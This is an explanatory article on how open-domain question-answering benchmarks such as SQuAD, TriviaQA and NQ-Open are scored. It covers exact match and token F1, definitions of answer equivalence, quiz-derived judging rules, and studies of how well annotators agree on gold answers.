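# Answer equivalence and the reliability of gold answers in open-domain question-answering benchmarks

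## How open-domain question answering is scored

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without an accompanying document. Given a question such as "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", a system returns a short piece of text. It may rely on what it learned in training or first search a large collection such as Wikipedia. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compared the first approach to a closed-book exam and the second to an open-book exam. Answers are scored the same way in both cases. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, defined the task's input as a question string and its output as an answer string, and left the source of evidence to the system's designer.

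Benchmark makers want researchers to be able to mark thousands of system answers without paying a person to read each one, so they store, for each question, one or more answers that people have already accepted as correct. These are called gold answers (or "reference answers" in some papers), and together they form the question's gold set. A grader, usually a short program, marks the system's answer by comparing it with the gold set.

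This procedure assumes that the gold answers are correct and that the program can detect when two texts give the same answer, even in different words, a relation researchers call answer equivalence. When either assumption fails, the grader may mark a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance).

### Where the gold answers come from

The usual scoring rules come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which was not an open-domain benchmark. Paid crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote questions about it and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. Every gold answer is therefore a span, a run of words copied from a given passage. Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each evaluation question. Lee and colleagues later dropped the paragraphs and reused the questions as an open-domain test.

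*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 96,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. If the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, as it was for about 93% of a sample of 200, the benchmark also accepts the other names that Wikipedia records for the same thing. For numbers and free phrases, it accepts only the quiz writer's answer.

Google's Natural Questions dataset is built from real Google Search queries. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open*, an annotator saw each question with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a short answer on the page if there was one. Five annotators did this for each development question. Lee and colleagues made the open version, NQ-Open, by keeping only questions with short answers, discarding the Wikipedia pages, and removing answers longer than five tokens (roughly, words).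 That left 3,610 test questions.

In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) counted an average of only 1.74 gold answers per question in NQ-Open. They pointed out that the extra answers come from annotators highlighting different words on the page. One might mark "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but nobody asked them to list every name he went by. NQ-Open's questions are also real search queries, typed by people who had no answer in mind, so they are more likely to have several good answers than quiz questions, whose writers start from a known answer.

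A gold set can also contain separate members of a list instead of different wordings of one answer, and nothing in the data marks the difference. For example, the dataset card shows the question "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa" with seven gold answers, one for each municipality. Under the rule described next, a system that names a single municipality earns full marks, while a system that names all seven in one line earns none.

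### Exact match

The standard rule is exact match, often shortened to EM. The official SQuAD scoring script, a copy of which Hugging Face hosts, applies it in these steps:

1. Put the response into lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse any run of spaces into one.
5. Clean each gold answer in the same way and compare. If the response is identical to any one of them, it scores 1; otherwise it scores 0.

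The benchmark score is the average over all questions, written as a percentage. The rule has lasted because it is quick to compute and gives the same mark on every run. However, it is so literal that it can reject a correct answer over a small difference in form. Step 2 deletes a hyphen without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and fails to match "s block". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) lists this pair among the correct answers that matching missed. Roberts and colleagues met the same problem with "April 15" and "April 15th". In tests for *Quasar* (2017), an early benchmark for systems that search and then read, human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero".

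### Token F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues added a second measure that gives partial credit. The script cleans both texts as before, splits them into tokens and counts the tokens they share, ignoring order. Precision is the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the gold answer. Recall is the share of the gold answer's tokens that also occur in the response. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

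Token-level F1 is twice the number of tokens shared by the response and the gold answer, divided by the total number of tokens in both. If there are several gold answers, the response keeps its best score.

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people on both measures by treating the second crowdworker's answer to each test question as a system's answer and marking it against the other crowdworkers' answers. With the passage in front of them, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1. Most of the mismatches came from words that did not matter, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". After the script removes "the", these answers have two and four tokens and share two, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, while exact match is 0.

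The Beijing question, which Kamalloo and colleagues use as an example, shows how both measures behave. The gold answer is "Peking".

| Response | After clean-up | Exact match | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | peking | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| Jicheng | jicheng | 0 | 0.00 | yes |
| It was formerly called Peking | it was formerly called peking | 0 | 0.33 | yes |

All three responses are correct, since Jicheng is an older name for the city, but only one gets full marks. The sentence has five tokens and shares one with the gold answer, so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 1/3. "Jicheng" scores zero on both exact match and F1, as would "Nanjing", a different city.

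A wrong answer can also receive partial credit. If the gold answer is "July 4, 1960" and a system answers "July 4, 1961", two of the three tokens match and F1 is 0.67, twice the score of the correct sentence about Peking.

Small differences in the clean-up also affect scores. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives "The country is Sweden" a token F1 of 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden", counting "the" as a token. The SQuAD clean-up removes the article, which raises the score to 0.50. "Token F1" can therefore refer to slightly different metrics in different papers.

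### Four ways the mark can be wrong

Sometimes the gold set lacks a valid alternative answer. Si and colleagues describe a system that answered "Tim Cook" when asked who runs Apple. The only gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match marked the response wrong.

Other questions have several good answers that differ in more than wording. Roberts and colleagues found the question "where does the us launch space shuttles from" with the single gold answer "florida", although Cape Canaveral or the Kennedy Space Center would do as well. Answers can also change over time. For the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, the gold answer was Karen Bradley, and their system gave her predecessor, James Brokenshire. Which answer is correct depends on when the question was asked, which the benchmark does not record. Jicheng is also partly a case of several good answers, because Beijing has had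 more than one earlier name.

A correct response can lose points for its length even when the gold set is complete. Kamalloo and colleagues cite "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" as a response that failed against the gold answer "1995". The memory-systems paper measured how much phrasing alone can change token F1 by running GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and varying only the instruction on how to answer. The average score was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. LoCoMo is not an open-domain benchmark, but token F1 is calculated the same way. The extra words in a long response may also be false, so *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) puts correct answers with valid additions and correct answers with invented ones in separate categories.

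Finally, the gold answer may itself be wrong. Joshi and colleagues read 100 of their own baseline system's responses that were marked wrong on TriviaQA. In three cases the gold answer was incorrect, and in three more the response was valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. A wrong gold answer can cause a correct response to be marked wrong or a response that repeats the error to be marked right, whereas the other three faults mostly produce false rejections under exact match.

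### Agreement between people, and kappa

Finding out how often these problems occur requires people to read the answers, and people disagree too. When Kamalloo and colleagues had two annotators judge whether 1,490 answers were correct, the annotators disagreed on 202 of them (13.6%).

Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who marked at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would give, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

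kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two invented samples below each contain 100 answers marked by annotators A and B.

| | Both mark correct | Only A marks correct | Only B marks correct | Both mark wrong | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
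| Mixed sample | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mostly correct sample | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the mixed sample, each annotator marks half the answers correct. By chance, they would both mark an answer correct 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both mark it wrong another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. In the other sample, each marks 90% correct, and chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The annotators differ on ten answers in each sample, but kappa falls by almost half from the mixed sample to the other. A low kappa on a benchmark where nearly every answer is correct may therefore reflect the lopsided sample more than careless annotators.

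Kamalloo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.728, using Fleiss's version, which pools the annotators' totals. With 86.4% observed agreement, this implies chance agreement of about one half, much as in the mixed sample. Most of the annotators' disagreements came from questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

### From copied spans to free text

These problems were not very pressing in 2016. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose spans partly because they are easier to score than free text. If the system and the annotator both copy from one paragraph, they will often copy the same words. In the open-domain version, they no longer had to use the same paragraph. Lee and colleagues' system still copied spans, but from more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text, so it could find a correct answer in a passage that no annotator had looked at.

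Later systems began to generate their answers. Roberts and colleagues trained T5, a model that generates text word by word, to answer from memory alone. They suspected that exact match would reject many correct answers, so they read 150 answers that it had rejected and found that 57 were not plain errors. Large language models added the problem of length, since they tend to reply in full sentences unless told otherwise.

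Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, call NQ-Open and TriviaQA saturated, meaning that strong models score too high on them to be told apart. Developers have moved to harder sets of short factual questions, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent model, uses the one that Haas and colleagues made. The F1 reported there combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts, unlike token F1. Faulty gold answers also matter more on a saturated benchmark, because they account for most of the marks lost by a model that rarely errs. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual clean-up of a range of benchmarks of simple tasks, and on several of them more than three quarters of the apparent model errors were due to faults in the benchmark.

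Research on smaller models still routinely uses the older sets and the older rule. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports exact match and token F1 on both sets, along with scores from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade answers. Exact match is lower because it rejects correct answers with extra words. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, used exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test whether switching off parts of two models with seven to eight billion parameters made them more accurate. They also had to check that the altered models were not just giving shorter answers, since that alone can raise the score.

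## What makes two answers equivalent

Researchers have to state what relation between two answers a grader should detect before they can build one that improves on exact match and token F1, or instruct the people whose judgements will test it. Three groups have defined this relation since 2022, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on some ordinary responses.

### A relation that runs one way

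Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, asked when a candidate answer (the system's response) can take the place of a gold answer. They set two conditions, both of which depend on the question and on the passage that the answers come from:

- The candidate contains at least the relevant information that the gold answer contains.
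- The candidate adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous material.

Answer equivalence need not hold in both directions, as an equivalence in mathematics must. "At least as good as" would be a more accurate name, since a candidate that improves on the gold answer also passes.

In one of their examples, the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The gold answer is "location", and a system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The system's answer passes because the extra words explain what is special about the location. If the long answer were the gold answer, "location" would fail because it leaves out that explanation. Token F1 is 0.14 in both cases because the formula is symmetric.

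A shorter answer can be equivalent to a longer one if the question makes the missing words clear. When the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. The two answers would not be equivalent if the question were about schools. When the question asks for a typical feature of Southern California's weather other than sunny days, "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain", although its token F1 against that answer is 0.67. Occasionally, equivalence also depends on the passage. "Queen Bees" can replace "women" as an answer about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, but only because the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor for women. Bulian and colleagues checked 100 examples and estimated that 2–3% needed a close look at the passage.

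To collect judgements, they showed raters the question, the passage, the gold answer and the candidate, and asked up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. If someone who asked this question received the candidate instead of the gold answer, would they learn at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does the candidate remove important information?
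4. Does the candidate add misleading or excessively superfluous information?

The rating ends if the rater answers "yes" to question 1 or question 2. The candidate counts as equivalent only if the rater answers "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. The last two questions record why a near miss failed. An early version asked only whether the candidate could be used in place of the gold answer, which confused raters often enough that Bulian and colleagues spelled out the conditions. They also kept the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might understand it differently.

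Some experimental evidence supports the one-way definition. BEM, a metric trained on these ratings, agreed with the raters on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a symmetric version.

The definition still leaves the rater to decide what is "important" and what is "excessive", for example, whether the month is an important part of a date. Quiz competitions, where contestants may dispute a ruling, face such questions regularly and have written much more specific rules.

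### Rules borrowed from quiz competitions

*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) argued that running a benchmark is much the same as running a trivia tournament, and that researchers had ignored what tournament organisers know. Quiz writers tell contestants how specific to be, with phrases such as "day and month required", and tell judges how to rule on likely responses. For a question whose answer is "potential energy", one writer told judges to accept "gravitational potential energy", to reject "potential", and to ask for more if the contestant said only "energy". Automatic scoring has no equivalent of asking for more, because the question-answering system gets only one attempt.

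How much detail an answer needs also depends on why someone is asking. In *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber distinguish two traditions. In the Cranfield tradition, named after early experiments on library catalogues, a benchmark stands in for users who want information. In the Manchester tradition, named after the university where Alan Turing proposed his test, the questioner already knows the answer and is testing the answerer. The paper places Natural Questions in the Cranfield tradition and TriviaQA in the Manchester one. An answer that satisfies a searcher may not be specific enough for an examiner.

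In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) credit Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber with the argument that researchers who use the trivia community's data should also study its rules. To do this, they took 200 examples from the test set of Bulian and colleagues on which BEM and the human raters disagreed, and looked for quiz rules that explained the disagreement. They used the rules of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the 2020 research competition EfficientQA, and National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), an organisation that has supplied American school and college competitions for about thirty years. They dropped rules that make sense only for speech, such as what to do when a contestant pronounces "koan" as "cone", which left seven rules. The examples below are theirs, lightly corrected for spelling.

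| Rule | What it requires | Question | Gold answer | Response | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aliases | Accept widely recognised names for the same thing | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | correct |
| 2. Numbers | Dates and figures must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | wrong |
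| 3. Less detail | Accept a shorter answer that keeps the essential information | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | correct |
| 4. More detail | Accept additions that contradict neither the question nor the gold answer | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | correct |
| 5. Semantic equivalence | The meaning must match; shared words are not enough | What flattens Aron's hand and wrist? | A boulder | A rock | wrong |
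| 6. Irrelevant information | Reject irrelevant or inaccurate additions | Protective coloring is common in what insect family? | Beetle | Beetle and Formicidae (ants) | wrong |
| 7. Other possible answers | Accept a correct answer that is missing from the gold set | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | correct |

Rules 3 and 4 are about specificity. Li and colleagues illustrate them with the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" The response "Europe" is wrong if the gold answer is "France" but acceptable if the gold answer is "Europe". The response is true in both cases, so the gold answer sets the required precision as well as recording the facts. This fits the one-way relation of Bulian and colleagues, under which "France" can replace "Europe" but not the other way round.

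A gold answer can also be more specific than the question requires. On *Jeopardy!*, contestants had to name a type of fiber-optic instrument that a surgeon could use to look inside you. The expected answer was "laparoscope", and a contestant who said "endoscope", the more general term, was marked wrong. A panel of judges later ruled that "endoscope" was also correct. The clue's wording did not require a narrower term. Comparing the two terms without the clue would not show that both were acceptable.

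The rules sometimes conflict. Li and colleagues mark "2021" wrong against the gold answer "Jan 20, 2021" for the date Joe Biden became president, because rule 2 requires an exact date. Under rule 3, the same response might pass as a shorter answer that keeps the essentials. A few of their other rulings are harsh. They mark "Paris is the largest city in France" wrong when the question asks for the capital of France, on the grounds that it conveys different information, even though it names the right city.

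NAQT's own rules are more detailed, at least for names. Under NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines*, judges generally accept a surname, a pseudonym, a birth name or a nickname that nearly everyone knows, so "LBJ" is acceptable for Lyndon Johnson but "Landslide Lyndon" is not. A given name alone is not enough. For typed answers, NAQT accepts "Edmonton" or "Edmonton Oi" for the Edmonton Oilers, but not "Edmonton Fla", which suggests that the player was about to type "Flames". Benchmarks made from quiz questions did not adopt such rules. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite SearchQA, a benchmark built from *Jeopardy!* clues, in which the gold answer to a clue about the author of *Life on the Mississippi* is "Mark Twain". Most metrics would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong, though it would count as correct on the show.

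### Eight classes instead of two

Bulian and colleagues' raters and the quiz judges both give yes-or-no verdicts. *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, from September 2026, instead uses eight classes, ranked by quality. Its example question is "Name three cities in Europe". The gold answer and responses below are invented to illustrate the classes, and the ranks are the ones the paper uses to test metrics.

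| Class | Meaning | Response when the gold answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the gold answer | Paris, Rome and Madrid | 6 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | Madrid, Rome and the French capital | 6 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon | 6 |
| Overinclusive-valid | The correct answer plus true information | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 5 |
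| Partial | Only part of the required information | Paris and Rome | 4 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | The correct answer plus false information | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 2 |
| Invalid | A wrong answer | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | 1 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the gold answer or the question's premise | Europe has no cities | 0 |

The main novelty is the split between true and false additions. In the 2022 rating task, question 4 covers "misleading" and "excessive superfluous" information together, so a "yes" does not show whether the candidate contained a falsehood or was merely long-winded. Rule 6 of the quiz-derived list also treats irrelevant and inaccurate additions alike. The difference matters a good deal for language models, which add explanations without being asked, because users lose little by reading an extra true sentence but may believe a false one.

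True additions seem to be much more common than false ones. Annotators sorted about 1,000 answers from each of three models into the eight classes. They put 213 of GPT-4o's answers in the overinclusive-valid class and 6 in the overinclusive-invalid class. The counts were 225 and 16 for Qwen3-8B, and 114 and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, the models were instructed to be concise, and a model writing at length would have more opportunities to add something false.

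The order of the classes is a choice, and *How Correct Is Your Answer?* acknowledges that "there is no taxonomy-free notion" of how correct an open-ended answer is. Whether an incomplete answer is better or worse than a complete one with true but unnecessary information depends on the use, and the paper allows others to reorder these adjacent classes. Each answer also gets only one label. "Paris, Rome and Cairo" is incomplete and contains a false claim, but the annotator has to pick one of the two faults.

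### One question under three schemes

The differences are easiest to see on a single question. Natural Questions includes the query "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics", with gold answers 1960 and 1980. Suppose instead that the question is "When did the US hockey team win the Olympics?" and the only gold answer is "February 1980". The verdicts below come from applying the written definitions by hand, and the trained metrics that go with them might give different results.

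| Response | Token F1 | Answer equivalence | Quiz-derived rules | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 1980 | 0.50 | equivalent | correct | equivalent |
| 24 February 1980 | 0.80 | equivalent | correct (more detail) | overinclusive-valid |
| 1980 | 0.67 | not equivalent (month missing) | wrong (inexact date) | partial |
| 1960 | 0.00 | not equivalent (different answer) | correct (other possible answer) | alternative-correct |
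| February 1980, in Moscow | 0.67 | not equivalent (misleading addition) | wrong (inaccurate addition) | overinclusive-invalid |
| 1984 | 0.00 | not equivalent (different answer) | wrong | invalid |

Exact match marks all six responses wrong. Token F1 gives "1980", which is true but a little vague, the same score as the response that wrongly places the tournament in Moscow instead of Lake Placid.

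The 2022 definition and the quiz-derived rules give different verdicts only on "1960". That response is true, since the American men did win that year, but it is a completely different answer from "February 1980", so the rating stops at question 1. The verdict on "1980" is less certain than it looks in the table. A rater who thinks that nobody asking this question cares about the month would call it equivalent, and a quiz judge could appeal to rule 3. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by storing the gold answer at several levels of detail.

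The eight classes distinguish between responses that the other two schemes simply mark as failures. "1980" ranks above the Moscow response, which ranks above "1984". To calculate accuracy, however, an evaluator must decide which classes count as correct, and including "partial" changes "1980" from a failure to a pass.

### Equivalent is not the same as correct

The disagreement over "1960" is about what a grader is for. For a given question, equivalence is a relation between a response and a gold answer, while correctness is a relation between a response and the facts. Bulian and colleagues deliberately reward only responses equivalent to a gold answer. They contrast this with the EfficientQA competition, where people also gave credit for correct answers missing from the gold set.

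No comparison with the gold answer can reliably determine whether a response is correct if it uses only the texts and what they mean. The responses "1960" and "1984" each name a year other than the gold answer, 1980, and neither implies the gold answer or follows from it. If the American men had won in 1984 and lost in 1960, the question, the gold answer and both responses would read the same, but the right verdicts would be reversed. A comparison of the texts would give the same verdicts in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one of them. To get both right, a grader has to know who won in 1960 and 1984, and the gold answer does not contain that information.

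Rule 7 therefore differs from the other six because the judge has to look something up to apply it. The judge can apply rules 1 to 6 with only the gold answer and a reasonable knowledge of names and words. Judging an alternative-correct answer also requires looking something up. The instructions for writing examples of this class call for an answer that neither follows from the gold answer nor implies it, and CAP, the metric that accompanies the eight classes, gives such answers low scores because it tests for implication.

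A *Jeopardy!* clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a nineteenth-century entry. The expected answer was Moscow, but a contestant said Saint Petersburg. The panel later accepted the response because, as Li and colleagues explain, Russia's capital moved from Saint Petersburg to Moscow in 1918, during Kropotkin's lifetime. Comparing the two city names would not have been enough to reach that ruling.

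Such answers may be common. In the annotation of model answers described above, 235 of GPT-4o's roughly 1,000 answers were alternative-correct, as were 242 of Qwen3-8B's and 102 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A grader that accepted only equivalent answers would mark them all wrong. The share is probably lower on ordinary factual benchmarks, because the annotated questions came from multiple-choice exams, and a question with one right choice can have many right answers once the options are removed. Only one annotator labelled each answer, so some labels may be mistaken.

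Adding gold answers helps when a question has few correct answers, as with Olympic victories, though someone still has to decide what the question covers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger point out that the stored answers 1960 and 1980 ignore the American women's team, which won in 1998 and 2018, and assume that "hockey" means ice hockey. Listing every correct answer to "Name three cities in Europe" is impractical, since just 100 cities yield 161,700 different sets of three.

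An answer can also be equivalent to the gold answer and still be wrong, if the gold answer is false. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber accidentally provide an example. To illustrate specificity, they imagine a system that answers "Bush" when asked who appointed Scalia to the Supreme Court, and "George W. Bush" when pressed for more detail. But Ronald Reagan appointed Antonin Scalia, in 1986. If "George W. Bush" were the gold answer, "President George W. Bush" would be wrong but equivalent to it under any of the three schemes.

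Extra detail in an answer is also hard to judge. Bulian and colleagues' raters could check additions against a passage, but open-domain systems generate details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, that may appear in no available passage. Raters without a passage would need background knowledge or time to look each detail up. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted such additions as equivalent, whether or not anything supported them.

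Correctness also depends on time. Bulian and colleagues note that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022, and suggest recording when and where each annotation was made. An older solution was to tie the answer to a document. In the question-answering task of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, human assessors followed the *Judging Guidelines* and judged answers to questions such as "Who is President of the United States?" according to the document that the system cited, even if that document was mistaken. A system got no credit for offering a list of possible answers.

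Quiz organisers expect some cases that the gold set cannot settle. When a contestant protests and the staff cannot resolve the dispute, they write a summary that all parties accept and send it, without names, to outside experts. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger proposed the same for benchmarks. All teams would submit their systems at once, the organisers would then reveal the questions and answers, and the teams could protest rulings before anyone computed a score. This would require a new, smaller test set every year, whereas a fixed gold set can be reused for as long as researchers want.

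## How often people agree on the gold answer

Few benchmarks have a procedure for protesting answers, so the first annotators' answers usually stand. To find out whether other people would give the same answers, researchers ask several people the same question and compare their responses.

### Assessors at TREC

TREC's first question-answering track was the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. Voorhees and Tice asked in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000) whether TREC's evaluation method for document search would also work for question answering. In document search, assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but replacing one assessor's judgements with another's hardly changes the ranking of the search systems.

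In question answering, assessors also had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question, yet the comparison between systems remained stable. This is probably because an assessor's strictness affects every system's score. An assessor who insists on full names, for example, will mark down surnames from any system.

This finding applies to the ranking of the systems, not to their scores. A system could score 50% with one assessor and 60% with another, and neither score would be the true one. The ranking could also change if one system usually gave only surnames and its rivals did not, or if the systems scored so closely that a few disputed answers decided their order. Voorhees and Tice also warned that TREC's judgements would be hard to reuse. In document search, an old judgement still applies when a new system finds the same document, because each document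 has an identifier. Answers have no identifiers, and a new system may word its answer in a way that no assessor has judged.

### Natural Questions

Benchmarks with fixed gold sets ask people to write or mark answers in advance. The most detailed study of how they differ comes from the makers of Google's dataset, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, published in 2019. Their questions were search queries of at least eight words that several people had typed. About 50 annotators worked on them and spent an average of 80 seconds on each, making three decisions:

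1. Is it a good question? Annotators decided this before they saw the Wikipedia page, and rejected questions that were ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a false assumption or asking for an opinion.
2. Which part of the page answers it? They marked the earliest paragraph, table or list that contained enough information (the "long answer"), or recorded that there was none.
3. Which words in that part are the short answer? They marked one or more names or phrases, chose yes or no, or recorded that no short answer was possible.

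Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%. One annotator labeled each training question, and five labeled each evaluation question. If at least two of the five found an answer, a system had to return one of the answers they had marked. Otherwise it had to return nothing.

To check the quality of the labels, the four experts who wrote the annotation guidelines judged a sample of answers separately, then met to agree on a verdict for each.

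| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

A debatable answer is one that a reasonable person could accept but another could question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count these answers as correct, which gives a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. If debatable answers are counted as wrong, precision for short answers falls to 51%. The experts judged whether the passage supported the answer, so they could have missed errors in Wikipedia itself.

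Kwiatkowski and colleagues then collected 24 more annotations for each sampled question. The more annotators found an answer on the page, the more likely the sampled answer was to be right. Where at least 40% of them found a long answer, the experts had accepted 114 of 122 sampled answers. Where fewer did, about 35% of the 17 answers were wrong. The paper gives the number of wrong answers as 11 of 17, but six of 17 fits both the percentage and the overall error rate. This result is part of the reason for the two-out-of-five rule.

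Annotators who agree on the answer may still mark different words. For the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the 25 annotators produced 11 distinct but correct short answers. Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six chose a more precise answer, such as a phrase about the pulmonary arteries, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer.

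These counts show how much a gold set depends on who writes it. After the usual clean-up, which deletes "the", eight of the 25 annotators gave "lungs". If the gold set came from one annotator chosen at random, exact match would reject the response "lungs" 68% of the time. With five annotators chosen at random, it would reject "lungs" about 12% of the time.

Pooling answers from more people raises agreement considerably. Scored against five others, a single annotator reached an F1 of 57.5% on short answers. This F1 is based on the precision and recall of whole answers, not on word overlap. A "super-annotator", which returned the most popular answer among 20 people if at least eight of them had found one, reached 75.7%.

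NQ-Open keeps less of this information. Lee and colleagues kept a question if even one annotator had given a short answer, and the scoring ignores votes for "no answer". *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) reports, from the original annotations, that most of the five annotators had given no short answer for 33.9% of the test questions, so the gold answers for these questions come from a minority of annotators. The 25-way study suggests that such answers are more often wrong, although it showed this for long answers.

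Min and colleagues also calculated that two annotators' answers to an NQ-Open test question match 49.2% of the time. They compared the answers as strings, so they probably counted "lungs" and "to the lungs" as a disagreement. Agreement in meaning must be higher.

### Questions with more than one answer

Annotators for Natural Questions looked at one page that someone else had chosen. To see how many answers people would find if they could search for themselves, Min and colleagues gave crowdworkers 14,042 questions from NQ-Open and a search box for English Wikipedia, and asked for every plausible answer to each question. Workers who found several answers had to rewrite the question for each one, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted.

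Two workers separately listed answers for each development and test question. A third then reviewed both lists and could accept, reject or combine them. Only one worker handled each training question, and nobody reviewed the result. For questions such as "When does the new Family Guy season come out?", workers covered at most the three latest events before 2018, since the full list would have been unmanageable.

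About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer. Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the annotated development questions by type of ambiguity, and some had several types.

| What is unclear | Share | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In what season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | 5 (informally); 7 (legally) |
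| Which property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25 or 26, depending on whether a bonus episode counts |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.); 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group); Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
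| Which date | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | October 1, 2017; September 25, 2016; and so on |
| Which part of the question | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill; Victor Hope |

These questions came from a dataset whose annotators were told to discard ambiguous ones. But the annotators judged each question before seeing any page, and much of the ambiguity appears only after some research. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" looks clear, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A classifier that saw only the question could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones 67% of the time, little better than the 60% it would get by always guessing the more common type.

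A small piece of evidence suggests that most of the ambiguity is real. Min and colleagues examined 15 questions with several answers for which their system had given just one. That answer was arguably the most likely one in four cases, but in the other 11 it was hard to prefer any answer over the rest. The figure of one half may still include some readings that searchers rarely have in mind, such as the date of the premiere in the Harry Potter question.

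People differed more over which answers they found than over which ones they accepted. The lists from the two workers who searched separately scored 60.8 for overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. For 39% of the questions, the two lists were different and the third worker, who reviewed them, accepted both. When two of the paper's authors reviewed 50 questions in the same way, their lists and the third worker's scored 89.0. Agreement was easier to reach in review because the reviewers started from the same proposals.

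Min and colleagues' answer lists lacked the NQ-Open gold answer for 29.4% of development questions, so they checked 50 of these cases. In 44% of them the answers were worded differently, in 14% the answer changes with time, and in 26% the NQ-Open answer was wrong. If the same share holds for all such cases, about 7.6% of development questions have a wrong gold answer, though with a sample of 50 the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The estimate leaves out errors that both datasets share.

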